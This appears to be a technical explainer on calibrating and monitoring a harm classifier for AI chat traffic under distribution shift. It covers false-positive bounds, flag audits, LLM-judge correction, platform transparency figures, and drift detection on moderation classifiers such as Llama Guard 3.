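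The operator cannot verify covariate shift either, since that requires comparing source labels with target labels it does not have. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that if no input occurs in both samples, any labels are consistent with covariate shift. In their example, the source consists of the odd-numbered points along a line, all with one label, and the target consists of the even-numbered points, all with the other label. Covariate shift holds because no point has two labels. The two sets of points are spread along the line almost identically, yet the best cut-off for the source gets nearly every target point wrong.

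The same paper describes pairs of tasks that look identical to a learner without target labels, but reweighting greatly improves the classifier in one and makes it much worse in the other. An operator that reweights its calibration set can check that the weighted inputs resemble live traffic, but it cannot tell from those data whether the new threshold is better than the old one.

### Counting unfamiliar inputs at their worst

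An operator willing to assume covariate shift for familiar requests can still assume the worst case for unfamiliar ones. It estimates false flags on familiar requests from the source data, with weights if necessary, and counts every flag on unfamiliar requests as false. At the example's current threshold, this gives 490 + 600 = 1,090 false flags, so the operator knows it may be over budget.

It can then set a separate threshold for each part. Suppose it allows 90 flags a day on the new requests and lowers the false-positive rate on familiar traffic to 0.04%, or about 392 false flags a day. False flags then total at most 482, which is within the budget whatever the new requests turn out to be. If the classifier has diminishing returns, it still catches at least 75% of the harmful exchanges in familiar traffic, or about 735 a day. A cap on all flags would allow only 499 in total, including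 correct ones. But with separate thresholds, at most 90 of the 20,000 new requests get flagged, even if all of them are attacks.

*Certify or Refuse* calculates how much unfamiliar traffic such a scheme can tolerate when a system may decline some questions. Suppose the system must answer 80% of questions with at most 5% of its answers wrong, and it makes no mistakes on familiar questions. It can meet both limits as long as no more than 24% of questions are unfamiliar. At 24%, it answers all the familiar questions, which are 76% of the total, and enough unfamiliar ones to make up the other 4%. Even if those are all wrong, they are only 5% of its answers. Above 24%, no method can guarantee both limits, however large the samples are.

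The weak point is deciding which text counts as familiar. If an old phrase gains a new coded meaning, any model that compares texts would still classify it as familiar. The operator would then apply the phrase's old probability of harm, and the worst-case bound would not cover that phrase.

A limit on the importance weights gives another bound when rare inputs have become more common. Ben-David notes that if no input is more than B times as common in the target as in the source, the target error rate is at most B times the source error rate. The same bound holds for the false-flag rate, apart from a small correction for prevalence. An operator that trusts a limit of 4 can set its threshold so that the false-flag rate on the source is a quarter of its budget, or 0.0125%, without estimating any individual weight. But the limit has to come from knowledge of the product and its users, since estimating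 the largest weight from data can require unrealistically large samples. For the request that grew from one in a million to 2% of traffic, B would be 20,000.

### Allowing for limited concept shift

Sensitivity analysis allows for the possibility that the probability of harm for familiar inputs may have changed between source and target. The operator assumes that it has changed by no more than a stated amount and calculates the worst result. Yang and colleagues measure the change by an odds ratio, which for a harm classifier is the odds that an input is harmful in the source divided by the odds that the same input is harmful in the target. A ratio of 1 for every input means that the covariate shift assumption holds.

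Let Γ be the largest ratio the operator considers possible. If the classifier produces N flags, and F of them would be false under covariate shift, then

false flags ≤ N × Γ × F / (N − F + Γ × F)

The two sides can be equal only if every flagged exchange is equally likely to be harmful. Any variation in that likelihood makes the worst case milder. The results below are for the example's original budget threshold, where 500 of the 1,300 daily flags are false.

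| Largest change in the odds (Γ) | False flags a day, at most | False-positive rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (covariate shift) | 500 | 0.050% |
| 1.2 | 557 | 0.056% |
| 1.6 | 650 | 0.065% |
| 2 | 722 | 0.072% |
| 5 | 985 | 0.099% |
| No limit | 1,300 | 0.130% |

The row for 1.6 matches the earlier case in which more senders of penetration-testing requests turned out to have permission. The last row gives the bound that uses only the flag rate. Sensitivity analysis thus covers the cases between trusting the old labels completely and ignoring them.

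The data cannot determine Γ, and Yang and colleagues treat the odds ratio as known. They prefer using an odds ratio to the approach of Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), who limit the influence of an unobserved variable, such as whether the sender has permission in the case of a harm classifier. Yang and colleagues find that limit hard to interpret because the same limit could describe a small effect spread over many values of the variable or a large effect on a few. An odds ratio is easier to discuss with a policy team, which may have a view on whether the odds of malice behind a given request could have halved since the labels were made.

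An operator that cannot settle on Γ can instead calculate how large a change each threshold withstands. At the budget threshold, any unfavourable change could break the budget. The high threshold produces 700 flags, of which 100 are false, and the odds would have to change about fifteenfold before its false-positive rate could exceed 0.05%. However, it also misses 200 more attacks a day.

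## What a small number of target labels adds

Reviewers can answer by reading a few hundred exchanges what no amount of unlabelled traffic can show, namely how many of the flags are false. They don't have to search the whole traffic, because every false positive is among the flagged exchanges, and the operator already has a list of those. The false-positive rate is

flag rate × harmless share of flags / (1 − π)

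The operator reads the flag rate from its logs, and reviewers estimate the harmless share. Prevalence barely affects the result when harm is rare.

### Auditing the flags

Suppose that after a change in traffic the classifier flags 1,000 of a day's million exchanges. Reviewers read 200 of the 1,000, chosen at random, and find that 80, or 40%, are harmless. About 400 of the day's flags are therefore false, and the false-positive rate is about 0.04%. The 95% confidence interval for the harmless share runs from about 33% to 47%, which puts the false-positive rate between roughly 0.033% and 0.047%. The threshold therefore meets the 0.05% budget. It would have failed the cap on unlabelled flags, which allows only 499. At a minute per exchange, the audit takes a little over three hours.

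A random sample of 200 exchanges from all traffic would probably contain no false flags. That would show only that the false-positive rate is below about 1.5%, which is thirty times the budget. Random labelling would need about 330,000 exchanges to match the audit's precision.

The audit also needs very few assumptions. Its confidence interval is valid because the flags to review are chosen at random, so the day's traffic can differ from the calibration data in any way, and can even consist largely of near-copies. Reviewers apply the current policy, so outdated labels don't affect the result. The result holds for the day of the audit, and for later days only if their traffic is similar.

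An operator that wants a guarantee with at most a 5% chance of failing uses a one-sided limit. With 80 harmless exchanges in 200, that limit is about 46% for the harmless share and 0.046% for the false-positive rate. The threshold would have passed with up to 87 harmless exchanges.

### Other thresholds and missed harm

Raising the threshold only removes flags, so the same upper limit holds at every stricter threshold. The operator can also reuse the reviews to estimate the rate at a stricter threshold separately. If 600 of the 1,000 flags score above it, about 120 of the 200 reviewed exchanges do too, and those 120 are a random sample of the 600. If 30 of them are harmless, the stricter threshold produces about 150 false flags a day, a rate of 0.015%. To find the loosest threshold that passes, the operator can test thresholds from strictest to loosest and stop at the first failure, as in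 the weighted test of Almeida, Bravo and colleagues.

The audit covers only exchanges that are already flagged, so it gives no information about the ones a lower threshold would add. To assess those, the operator needs silent test flags, which record the exchanges that score above a lower threshold without acting on them. Reviewers then read a sample of the exchanges that score between the two thresholds. Suppose the lower threshold would add 500 flags a day and reviewers find that 60 of 100 sampled exchanges are harmless. About 300 of the extra flags would be false, bringing the daily total to about 700 false flags and the false-positive rate to 0.07%, so the operator should keep the present threshold.

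Missed harm takes many more labels to measure, because it is spread over the 999,000 exchanges that the classifier did not flag. If 400 of those are harmful, a random sample of 200 contains 0.08 of them on average. Even if reviewers found none in the sample, there could still be about 15,000 missed exchanges a day. The audit found that about 600 flags were correct, so the detection rate could be as low as 4%. Estimating the number of misses to within about 20% would take about 240,000 labels, or 4,000 hours of reading. Reviewers can find misses faster by concentrating on exchanges that score just below the threshold, but this doesn't help with attacks that score as low as ordinary conversation.

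### Labelling only the highest scores

An operator can also use labels to clean a calibration set taken from live traffic. If it treats all of that traffic as harmless, the harmful exchanges hidden in it usually push the threshold up. Bashari and colleagues prove a bound on the average false-positive rate of a conformal threshold set this way. With n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful exchanges in the calibration set, the rate is at most

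α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − average share of harmful calibration exchanges at or below the threshold)

The bracket is positive if the threshold catches more than a share α of the harmful exchanges, which any useful classifier does. The method is then stricter than it needs to be. Hidden harmful exchanges raise the limit on the false-positive rate most if attackers write requests that all score below the threshold. The bracket then equals −α and the limit rises to α × (1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)), which is only a thousandth more than the budget at the example's prevalence.

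Label-Trim, the remedy that Bashari and colleagues propose, has three steps:

1. Sort the calibration set by score and have reviewers label the m highest.
2. Remove the ones that turn out to be harmful, and keep the harmless ones.
3. Compute the conformal threshold from everything that remains, labelled or not.

If the operator deleted the highest-scoring exchanges, it would also delete the harmless ones among them. It would then underestimate how high harmless scores can go and set the threshold too low.

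Labelling only some of the exchanges could break the guarantee, because the calibration set is then treated differently from a new exchange. The proof compares Label-Trim with an imaginary procedure that adds the new exchange to the set and labels the m + 1 highest scores. That procedure treats the new exchange like every other harmless one, and its threshold is never higher than Label-Trim's. If m is at most α(n + 1), where n is the size of the calibration set, the average false-positive rate is at most α + 1/(n₀ + 1), and it is lower if high-scoring harmful exchanges remain.

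Bashari and colleagues tested the method on nine data sets. Three were tables of numbers, including credit-card transactions. In the other six, normal items were photographs from one standard collection and outliers were images from elsewhere, such as house numbers or textures. Label-Trim had 50 labels in each run. The table gives averages over the six image sets, with 3% outliers in a calibration set of 3,000 and a false-positive limit of 1%.

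| Method | False-positive rate | Detection rate, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Delete the top 3% without labels | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| Calibrate only on 50 randomly labelled items | 0% | 0 |
| Label-Trim with 50 labels | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| Perfectly clean calibration set | 1.0% | 1.55 |

With the 50 random labels, the method never flagged anything because the smallest p-value they can produce is about 2%. Label-Trim recovered nearly all of the lost detection. It recovered less with 5% outliers (1.79, versus 1.96 for a clean set), since 50 labels cannot remove 150 outliers. Detection rates were low, and on the texture images Label-Trim raised detection from about 16% to 23%.

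These runs used more labels than the theorem allows, which is 30 for a 1% limit and 3,000 items. The false-positive rate still stayed within the limit, which Bashari and colleagues attribute to the outliers not being adversarial. At a 2% limit, where the theorem allows 60 labels, Label-Trim had a false-positive rate of 1.7% and detected 23% more than the method without cleaning.

In the running example, the operator can label up to 500 of a day's million exchanges. Suppose 430 of the 500 highest-scoring exchanges turn out to be harmful. The operator removes those 430, and the threshold falls until the classifier flags about 930 exchanges a day instead of 499. If the imaginary classifier from earlier has diminishing returns, it then catches at least 675 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, compared with at most 499 under the plain cap.

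With the same number of labels, a random audit can support a threshold with more flags than Label-Trim can. Label-Trim counts only the harmful exchanges that reviewers have seen, so 200 labels can prove at most 200 exchanges harmful, which raises the cap to about 700 flags. The audit of 200 random flags supported a threshold with 1,000, because a random sample also provides evidence about the flags nobody read.

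### Training on source and target together

Target labels can also improve the classifier itself. In Neyman-Pearson transfer learning, a learner uses many labelled examples from the source and a few from the target to seek the classifier with the lowest miss rate for harmful content in the target, subject to a limit on false positives.

Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning*, assume that harmless traffic has the same distribution in the old and new data and only the attacks differ. They show that a rule learned from old attacks can be right for new ones even when the two are very different. In the earlier example, harmless scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and old attacks one centred on 2. Suppose new attacks follow an equally wide curve centred on 4. The 5% threshold of 1.65 is best for both kinds of attack, whereas the threshold that minimises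 total errors for equally common classes would move from 1 to 2. If the new attacks have a narrower curve, the same threshold may not be best for both, because the likelihood ratio may stop rising with the score.

Even when the source and target have the same best rule, learning it takes more data from some sources than from others. Kalan and Kpotufe measure this with a transfer exponent, ρ. The error that remains after learning from n source attacks shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2ρ)). Halving the error takes four times as many attacks when ρ = 1 and sixteen times as many when ρ = 2. A source has a high exponent if few of its attacks fall near the boundary between flagging and passing.

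Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe (2025) turned this theory into a working method in *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*. The method trains a range of classifiers that give different weights to the source attacks, all tuned to about the allowed false-positive rate. It then discards every classifier whose miss rate on the target attacks is clearly worse than the best one's, which with 50 target attacks means worse by more than about 7 percentage points. From the rest, it picks the one that misses the fewest source attacks. A misleading source can do little harm, because the final choice is only among classifiers that already do well on the target.

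The experiments tested the method on heavy rain, loan defaults and simulated data, with 4,000 normal and 50 rare examples from the target and 2,500 rare examples from the source. The false-positive limit was 10% for loan defaults and 5% for the rest, with one percentage point of slack. The table shows how many rare cases each approach missed.

| Data | Transfer method | Source rare cases only | Target rare cases only | Both, pooled |
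|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, neighbouring regions | 26% | 40% | 29% | 39% |
| Heavy rain, United States and Africa | 37% | 70% | 40% | 72% |
| Loan defaults, older and younger borrowers | 57% | 83% | 83% | 84% |
| Simulated, source identical to target | 45% | 42% | 60% | 42% |

Pooling the source and target data worked well only when the source was identical to the target. The transfer method was best or nearly best in every case, and using it did not require knowing whether the source was relevant.

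None of this helps when harmless traffic changes. The later method by Kalan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) handles shifts in both classes, but it needs labelled target examples of each. It starts with classifiers that meet the false-alarm limit on the target's harmless examples and miss few of its attacks, then keeps those that also raise few false alarms on the much larger source data. Among these, it looks for a classifier that does well on attacks from both the source and the target. If there is none, it ignores the source attacks. In their test on rainfall data, with 40 target examples of each class and a 10% limit, the method stayed close to the limit, while training on the target alone exceeded it by more.

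The guarantee is far too loose for a budget of 0.05%. It allows the false-positive rate to exceed the budget by an amount that shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of harmless target labels. Ignoring constants, we would need 1/0.0005², or 4 million, labels to limit that excess to 0.05 percentage points. With δ = 5%, even the smallest constants the theorem permits raise the number above 100 million.

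The margin is so wide because it must cover every classifier the method might choose. An operator can avoid this margin by using transfer learning only to train the classifier and setting the threshold separately. The order-statistic rule needs 5,990 fresh harmless examples from the target to set the threshold, and an audit of silent flags needs a few hundred labels.

### Appeals and reviewers

User appeals provide labels, but the users who appeal are not a random sample of those flagged. Suppose that 5% of wrongly flagged users appeal and 1% of rightly flagged users do. From 400 false flags and 600 correct ones, the operator gets 26 appeals, of which 20 (77%) succeed, although only 40% of the flags are false. If a more visible appeal button doubles both rates, the number of successful appeals also doubles, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

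According to Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Meta took action against 66.6 million items of nudity and sexual content in late 2024, about twice as many as in the previous quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. That suggests Meta was removing more innocent material, but Davy points out that the increase doesn't show the share of removals that were wrong, because some people and groups are more likely to appeal than others.

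Disputes that reach an outside body are an even more selected sample. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, out-of-court bodies in the European Union reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. At Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, the share was over three quarters. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that some users won there because the platform never sent the content. Other cases concerned posts that a platform had left online, so an overturned decision is not always a false positive.

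A random audit avoids this selection, but its accuracy still depends on the reviewers. Their errors in the two directions partly cancel. If reviewers mislabel 5% of harmless flags and 5% of harmful ones, a true harmless share of 40% shows up as 41%. In a random sample of all traffic, the same 5% error rate would produce about 50,000 mistaken "harmful" labels per million exchanges, which would far outnumber the correct ones.

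Reviewer errors are more dangerous when they label harmless exchanges as harmful. Reviewers who know that the classifier has flagged everything in front of them may lean towards calling a doubtful exchange harmful. If they label one in five harmless flagged exchanges as harmful, a measured harmless share of 40% means a true share of 50%, and the operator in the example is just over budget while believing it has room to spare. The operator can make this less likely by mixing unflagged exchanges into the queue and hiding the scores. It can also have two people read each exchange independently, which shows how often they disagree but not which of them is right.

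### AI judges with a human correction

A language model can read all 1,000 flags in the example for very little money, but its mistakes may lean one way. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to measure that lean and subtract it. Writing 1 for harmless and 0 for harmful, the estimate is

harmless share = judge's average over all flags − average of (judge's label − human label) over the reviewed flags

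*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size, however bad the judge is, as long as the reviewed flags come from the same population as the rest.

Suppose the judge calls 450 of the 1,000 flags harmless. On the 200 that humans also read, it calls 90 harmless and the humans call 80 harmless. The judge therefore overstates the harmless share by 5 percentage points, so the corrected share is 45% − 5% = 40%, the same as before. If the judge and humans disagree on 20 of the 200, the interval for the false-positive rate narrows from 0.033%–0.047% to about 0.036%–0.044%, roughly the width that 490 human labels would give without the judge.

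Adding a poor judge's labels makes the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. In this example, that happens once the judge disagrees with the reviewers on more than about a quarter of the flags. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the judge's labels by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, that falls towards 0 for a useless judge. PPI++ is guaranteed to do no worse than human labels alone only in large samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that the basic method can be worse than ordinary statistics when labels are very scarce, and sets a minimum of 15 human labels in its software.

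*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also corrects the judge's bias, and shows that the choice of exchanges for human review affects how precise the estimate is. Its algorithm divides the human labels among the judge's verdicts instead of drawing them all at random. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the prediction-powered correction to search rankings, including in a live comparison of two versions of a product.

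The correction makes the judge's estimate agree with the human reviewers' labels, so it keeps the reviewers' errors. If the reviewers defer to the classifier, the corrected estimate will be biased toward the classifier's decisions.

A judge can also search the unflagged traffic for missed harm. If it marks 2,000 of the 999,000 unflagged exchanges as suspicious, and reviewers find 30 harmful ones in a random sample of 200 of those, then the classifier missed about 300 harmful exchanges that the judge caught. This is an estimated minimum for the classifier's misses, because it excludes harmful exchanges that the judge also missed. Estimating the number of those would again take a huge random sample.

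### Error rates in platforms' public reports

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish what the European Commission calls "the accuracy and rate of error" of their automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, which very large platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the results from the eight largest social networks. Here are four of them. Recall means the detection rate.

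| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% |

If all three measures describe the same set of items, a reader can use them to calculate the false-positive rate, which is not reported. YouTube's figures would mean that about 1.1% of items broke the rules, that the classifier caught one in 670 of them, and that its false-positive rate was about 0.0003%. The classifier would easily meet the example's budget and have an accuracy of almost 99% while missing nearly all the items that broke the rules.

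X's figures are consistent with each other only if about three quarters of the items broke the rules. They must therefore come from a test set very different from ordinary posts, so the false-positive rate of 0.6% that they imply is a poor guide to live traffic. Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same set of items. A precision of 94% means that false flags are at most 6% of items, and a recall of 95% means that misses are at most 5%, so the accuracy would have to be at least 89%, but Snapchat reported 84%. It gave its figures by country, so the overall values may be averages that cannot be combined in this way.

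Facebook's accuracy has been rounded to 100%, which is too imprecise for the calculation. Facebook reported taking about 172 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service in six months. If its 96% precision applied to all of them, nearly 7 million were mistakes. Trujillo and colleagues found about 184 million such actions in the public database where platforms must record each decision, so even the number of actions is uncertain by several percent.

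## Detecting drift and resetting the threshold after deployment

An audit measures the false-positive rate for one day's traffic, and the result goes out of date as traffic changes. Between audits, an operator can monitor the inputs, scores and flag rate without labels. A sudden change in any of them is a reason to audit again, but it does not show whether the false-positive rate has risen.

### What an alarm can mean

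The table shows four changes to the example's traffic, all at the original budget threshold.

| Change | Inputs | Scores | Flag rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe requests replace sports questions, and both score very low | Change | Barely change | 0.13% | 0.05% |
| Familiar attacks raise prevalence to 0.25% | Change slightly | Change slightly | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Biology questions grow to 20% of harmless traffic | Change | Change | 0.25% | 0.17% |
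| More senders of flagged requests have permission | Same | Same | 0.13% | 0.065% |

The first change is harmless, but a monitor that compares inputs could still raise an alarm. The second and third changes both double the flag rate, but only the third causes the classifier to exceed its budget. The fourth is a concept shift that doesn't show up in any of the three signals, so the operator needs to run some audits on a fixed schedule even when there is no alarm.

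Counting flags is the simplest check, and it covers the part of the score range that affects the budget. The example's classifier averages about 54 flags an hour, give or take 7. After the growth in biology questions, it averages about 104, so the operator would notice within an hour or two. The count can miss a problem if attacks become rarer while false flags become more common.

### Comparing recent scores with old ones

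Leong tested a monitor that compares whole score distributions, using four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small text classifiers with 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion. The monitor keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and compares them with a fixed reference sample of scores from harmless prompts. It computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic,

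D = largest value over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 95% of the reference scores but only 60% of recent ones are below 0.2, D is at least 0.35. To decide how large D must be for an alarm, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or public jailbreaks. All 800 runs eventually raised an alarm. In 694 of them (86.8%), the alarm came after the change and a matching stream of harmless prompts raised none. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. It varied a lot between classifiers:

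| Classifier | Delay, paraphrases | Delay, public jailbreaks | Delay, optimised suffixes | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

These delays show how fast the monitor detects a surge in attacks, because most of the new prompts were harmful and the old ones were all harmless. They are weak evidence of how fast it would detect a rise in false positives. In a simulation with DeBERTa's scores, the monitor detected the change in at least 80% of runs only once changed prompts made up 20% of traffic. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which adds up small deviations over time, reached that detection rate at 4% of traffic, after about 930 prompts.

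The growth in biology questions would be hard to detect with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor. The added questions replace 15% of harmless traffic, so they can change the true cumulative distribution of scores by at most 0.15 at any point. Leong's alarm levels for DeBERTa in two of the tests were 0.187 and 0.292, both above that limit. Chance variation might push the measured difference, D, above the alarm level, but the monitor could easily fail to trigger while the false-positive rate more than tripled.

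### False alarms in real traffic

Leong measured false alarms on streams of 500 prompts, which in the example arrive in 43 seconds. If the same rates held all day, the operator would get between 40 and 190 false alarms. Scoring only one exchange in a thousand for the monitor would reduce this to one false alarm every 5 to 25 days, but a delay of 40 prompts would then last about an hour.

The measured rates are also uncertain, because an alarm level set at the 97th percentile of only 50 streams depends on the two or three highest values. Even with 50 independent streams, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 12%, a range that includes all four rates in the table. Leong's streams overlapped, and some of the harmless prompts in the control streams were also used to set the alarm level.

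Live traffic is more varied than the reference prompts. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm level using the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Creative writing caused most of the increase, even though Leong had first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5. That step removed 62% of the creative prompts, so the classifier itself was producing many false positives on them.

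Live exchanges also come grouped in conversations, so the latest 100 scores may come from a handful of users. When they do, an ordinary change of topic looks like a change in overall traffic. Leong recommends sampling across independent sessions, which reduces this problem but does not remove the effects of busy hours or news events.

### Betting that the scores have changed

Leong's second monitor, the scan martingale, does not need a separate alarm level for each classifier. It gives every new score a p-value that is small if the score is unusually high or unusually low among 500 harmless reference scores. It then multiplies a gambler's capital by

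0.3 × p^(−0.7)

If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this factor averages exactly 1, so the capital does not tend to grow. The capital grows when a p-value is below about 0.18 and shrinks otherwise. The smallest possible p-value, 2/501, multiplies the capital by about 14. The monitor starts a new bet at every prompt, keeps the latest 50 running, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 1,000. Three scores in a row outside the reference range are enough to trigger an alarm.

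The false-alarm rate was at most 1% for each of the four classifiers, over 200 harmless streams per classifier. But Leong drew those streams from the same 500 scores that formed the reference, so they contained no harmless prompts of a new kind. The theoretical limit on false alarms covers a stretch of only 50 prompts, and it requires an assumption, which Leong does not prove, about reusing one reference sample.

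The scan martingale also missed many changes. When changed prompts made up 20% of traffic, it detected the change in 13% of the Llama Guard 3 streams, compared with 97% for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It is even less suited to a low false-positive limit. A rise in the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.17% adds only about one very high score in every 800 harmless exchanges, and the ordinary scores in between reduce the martingale's capital again.

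### Reweighting after an alarm

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt by reweighting the calibration scores. It trains a domain classifier on embeddings from before and after the change, and limits each weight to between 0.1 and 10. The adaptation failed without warning for three of the four classifiers. The domain classifier separated old and new prompts perfectly, so every old prompt received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights cancel out, so the threshold was essentially unchanged. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which an operator would normally take as a good sign.

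Leong got the weights to vary by compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers, but with 128 numbers the weights collapsed again. The system gave each prompt a set of possible labels that should contain the true label 90% of the time. On public jailbreaks, compressing to 32 numbers raised the share of sets that contained it from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

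A control experiment suggests that an operator can catch the failure simply by testing its domain classifier on held-out prompts. Leong split harmless prompts at random into fake "old" and "new" groups. For Text-Moderation, the domain classifier distinguished the groups with 94% accuracy on its training data, but did no better than chance on held-out prompts.

Leong measured the recovered coverage only on harmful prompts, so it provides no evidence about false positives, and the false-positive rate after adaptation was not measured separately. The calibration prompts were all harmless, so the experiment changed the share of harmful content as well as the wording.

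### Estimating which decisions are wrong

Tracking likely mistakes could make a monitor more useful than tracking any change in scores. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) trains two small probes on the classifier's internal state. One estimates the probability that a "harmless" decision is wrong under the operator's policy, and the other does the same for "harmful" decisions. The training labels come from a language model that applies the written policy. If a decision is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

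Across three classifiers and two data sets, the corrections always increased agreement with the policy. They caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had passed. The share of harmless items blocked changed by between −5.3 and +7.0 percentage points, so an operator would have to check that the corrected system, not just the original classifier, stays within the limit on that share.

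To detect drift, the system counts the decisions whose estimated chance of being correct is below 50%, and those for which it is below 95%. It keeps separate counts for the two kinds of decision and runs a cumulative-sum test on each. If the requests stay the same but become acceptable, the counts do not change, so this monitor cannot detect such a concept shift either.

Sandoval and Topcu tested the probe-based monitor on Llama Guard 3 by gradually adding harmful categories that the probes had not seen. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category reached 11.5% of traffic. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the classifier's scores raised an alarm later, at 13.4%, but it raised no false alarms in 90 streams without drift, while the monitor raised 14. To test whether the monitor could detect a rise in the classifier's false positives, they added harmless items that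 the classifier was known to block. It raised an alarm in all 20 runs, but only when these items reached a median of 5.7% of traffic, over a hundred times the example's false-positive budget.

An alarm starts a repair with a fixed label budget. The operator labels 300 fresh items, retrains the probes, and tests them on another 300 labelled items. If they fail, the operator can add 300 training labels up to three more times before having to retrain the classifier itself. The repair passed in 79 of 100 cases, 64 of them at the first attempt, and the median repair used 600 labels. Without the label limit, 87 passed.

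Passing the test did not always mean an improvement. The updated probes caught more harmful content than the old ones in 44 of the 79 repairs, and the median gain across all 79 was 1.4 percentage points. The test also allowed the share of harmless items blocked to rise by 5 percentage points, 100 times the example's false-positive budget. A stricter test would require far more labels, because even zero false flags among 300 harmless items is consistent with a true false-positive rate of 1%.

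After a repair, the system treats the new mix of traffic as normal. When Sandoval and Topcu ran several campaigns in a row, two of the five sequences ended with a new harmful category that raised no alarm. By then, the reference traffic already contained a large share of earlier attacks. An operator that updates its reference after every change should therefore also keep an older one.

### When a new classifier changes the scores

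Retraining a classifier can make its threshold invalid even if traffic stays the same. A threshold of 0.9 might flag 0.05% of harmless exchanges with the old version and 0.3% with the new one. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, measured a similar effect in a question-answering system that should leave the correct answer out of its list of candidates at most 10% of the time. After a switch to a weaker model, the system left out the correct answer 16.4% of the time with a threshold based on the old model's scores and 9.9% of the time with one based on the new model's scores.

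*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco that keeps the meaning of scores fixed across model updates. For each new version, the operator runs the classifier on a set of harmless examples and sorts the scores. Each score's rank gives an estimate of the false-positive rate when that score is used as the threshold. The method then converts the raw scores to a scale on which 0.3 always means a rate of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. The example's budget of 0.05% corresponds to 0.56 on this scale, so other software can keep using 0.56 after every update, while the raw threshold changes.

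Berlin tested the conversion on credit-card transactions, using 59,706 legitimate ones to fit it and 139,315 others to check it.

| Intended false-positive rate | Measured rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1005% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.0093% | 7.2% |

The second measurement is based on only 13 false flags, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0050% to 0.0160%. By Berlin's rule of thumb, estimating a rate of 0.05% to within a quarter of its value takes about 128,000 harmless examples. The test used one fraud detector and a random split of one data set, so it did not include a retrained model or a change in traffic.

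The conversion assigns each score the median of its likely false-positive rates, with no safety margin, so the true rate is higher than the stated one about half the time. An operator who wants a guarantee can instead apply the order-statistic rule to each new version's scores, as long as the calibration examples weren't used in training.

Berlin's method assumes that harmless traffic is stable and that mainly the attacks change. If biology questions became more common, a converted score of 0.56 would still nominally correspond to flagging 0.05% of harmless exchanges, but the classifier would actually flag 0.17%. Refitting at each release corrects this only if the operator also updates the harmless examples.

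### A maintenance cycle

An operator can combine these checks with the cap and the audit:

1. Start with the cap on unlabelled flags, which in the example allows 499 a day. Record silent test flags at lower thresholds.
2. Have reviewers read a random sample of those test flags, and lower the threshold only as far as the audit supports.
3. Watch the flag count, the scores and the inputs, and repeat the audit on a fixed schedule as well as after an alarm.
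4. If an audit shows too many false flags, go back to the cap until there is enough evidence for a new threshold.
5. After changing the classifier or the threshold, collect a new reference sample from many separate sessions.

The best response between an alarm and the audit depends on which error is worse. Going back to the cap at once protects harmless users, but if the extra flags come from real attacks, most of them will get through. Since a small audit takes only a few hours, an operator more worried about attacks can leave the threshold alone until reviewers have finished. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) also ties the response to labels, using an error limit from a small random sample to decide which actions the system may take.

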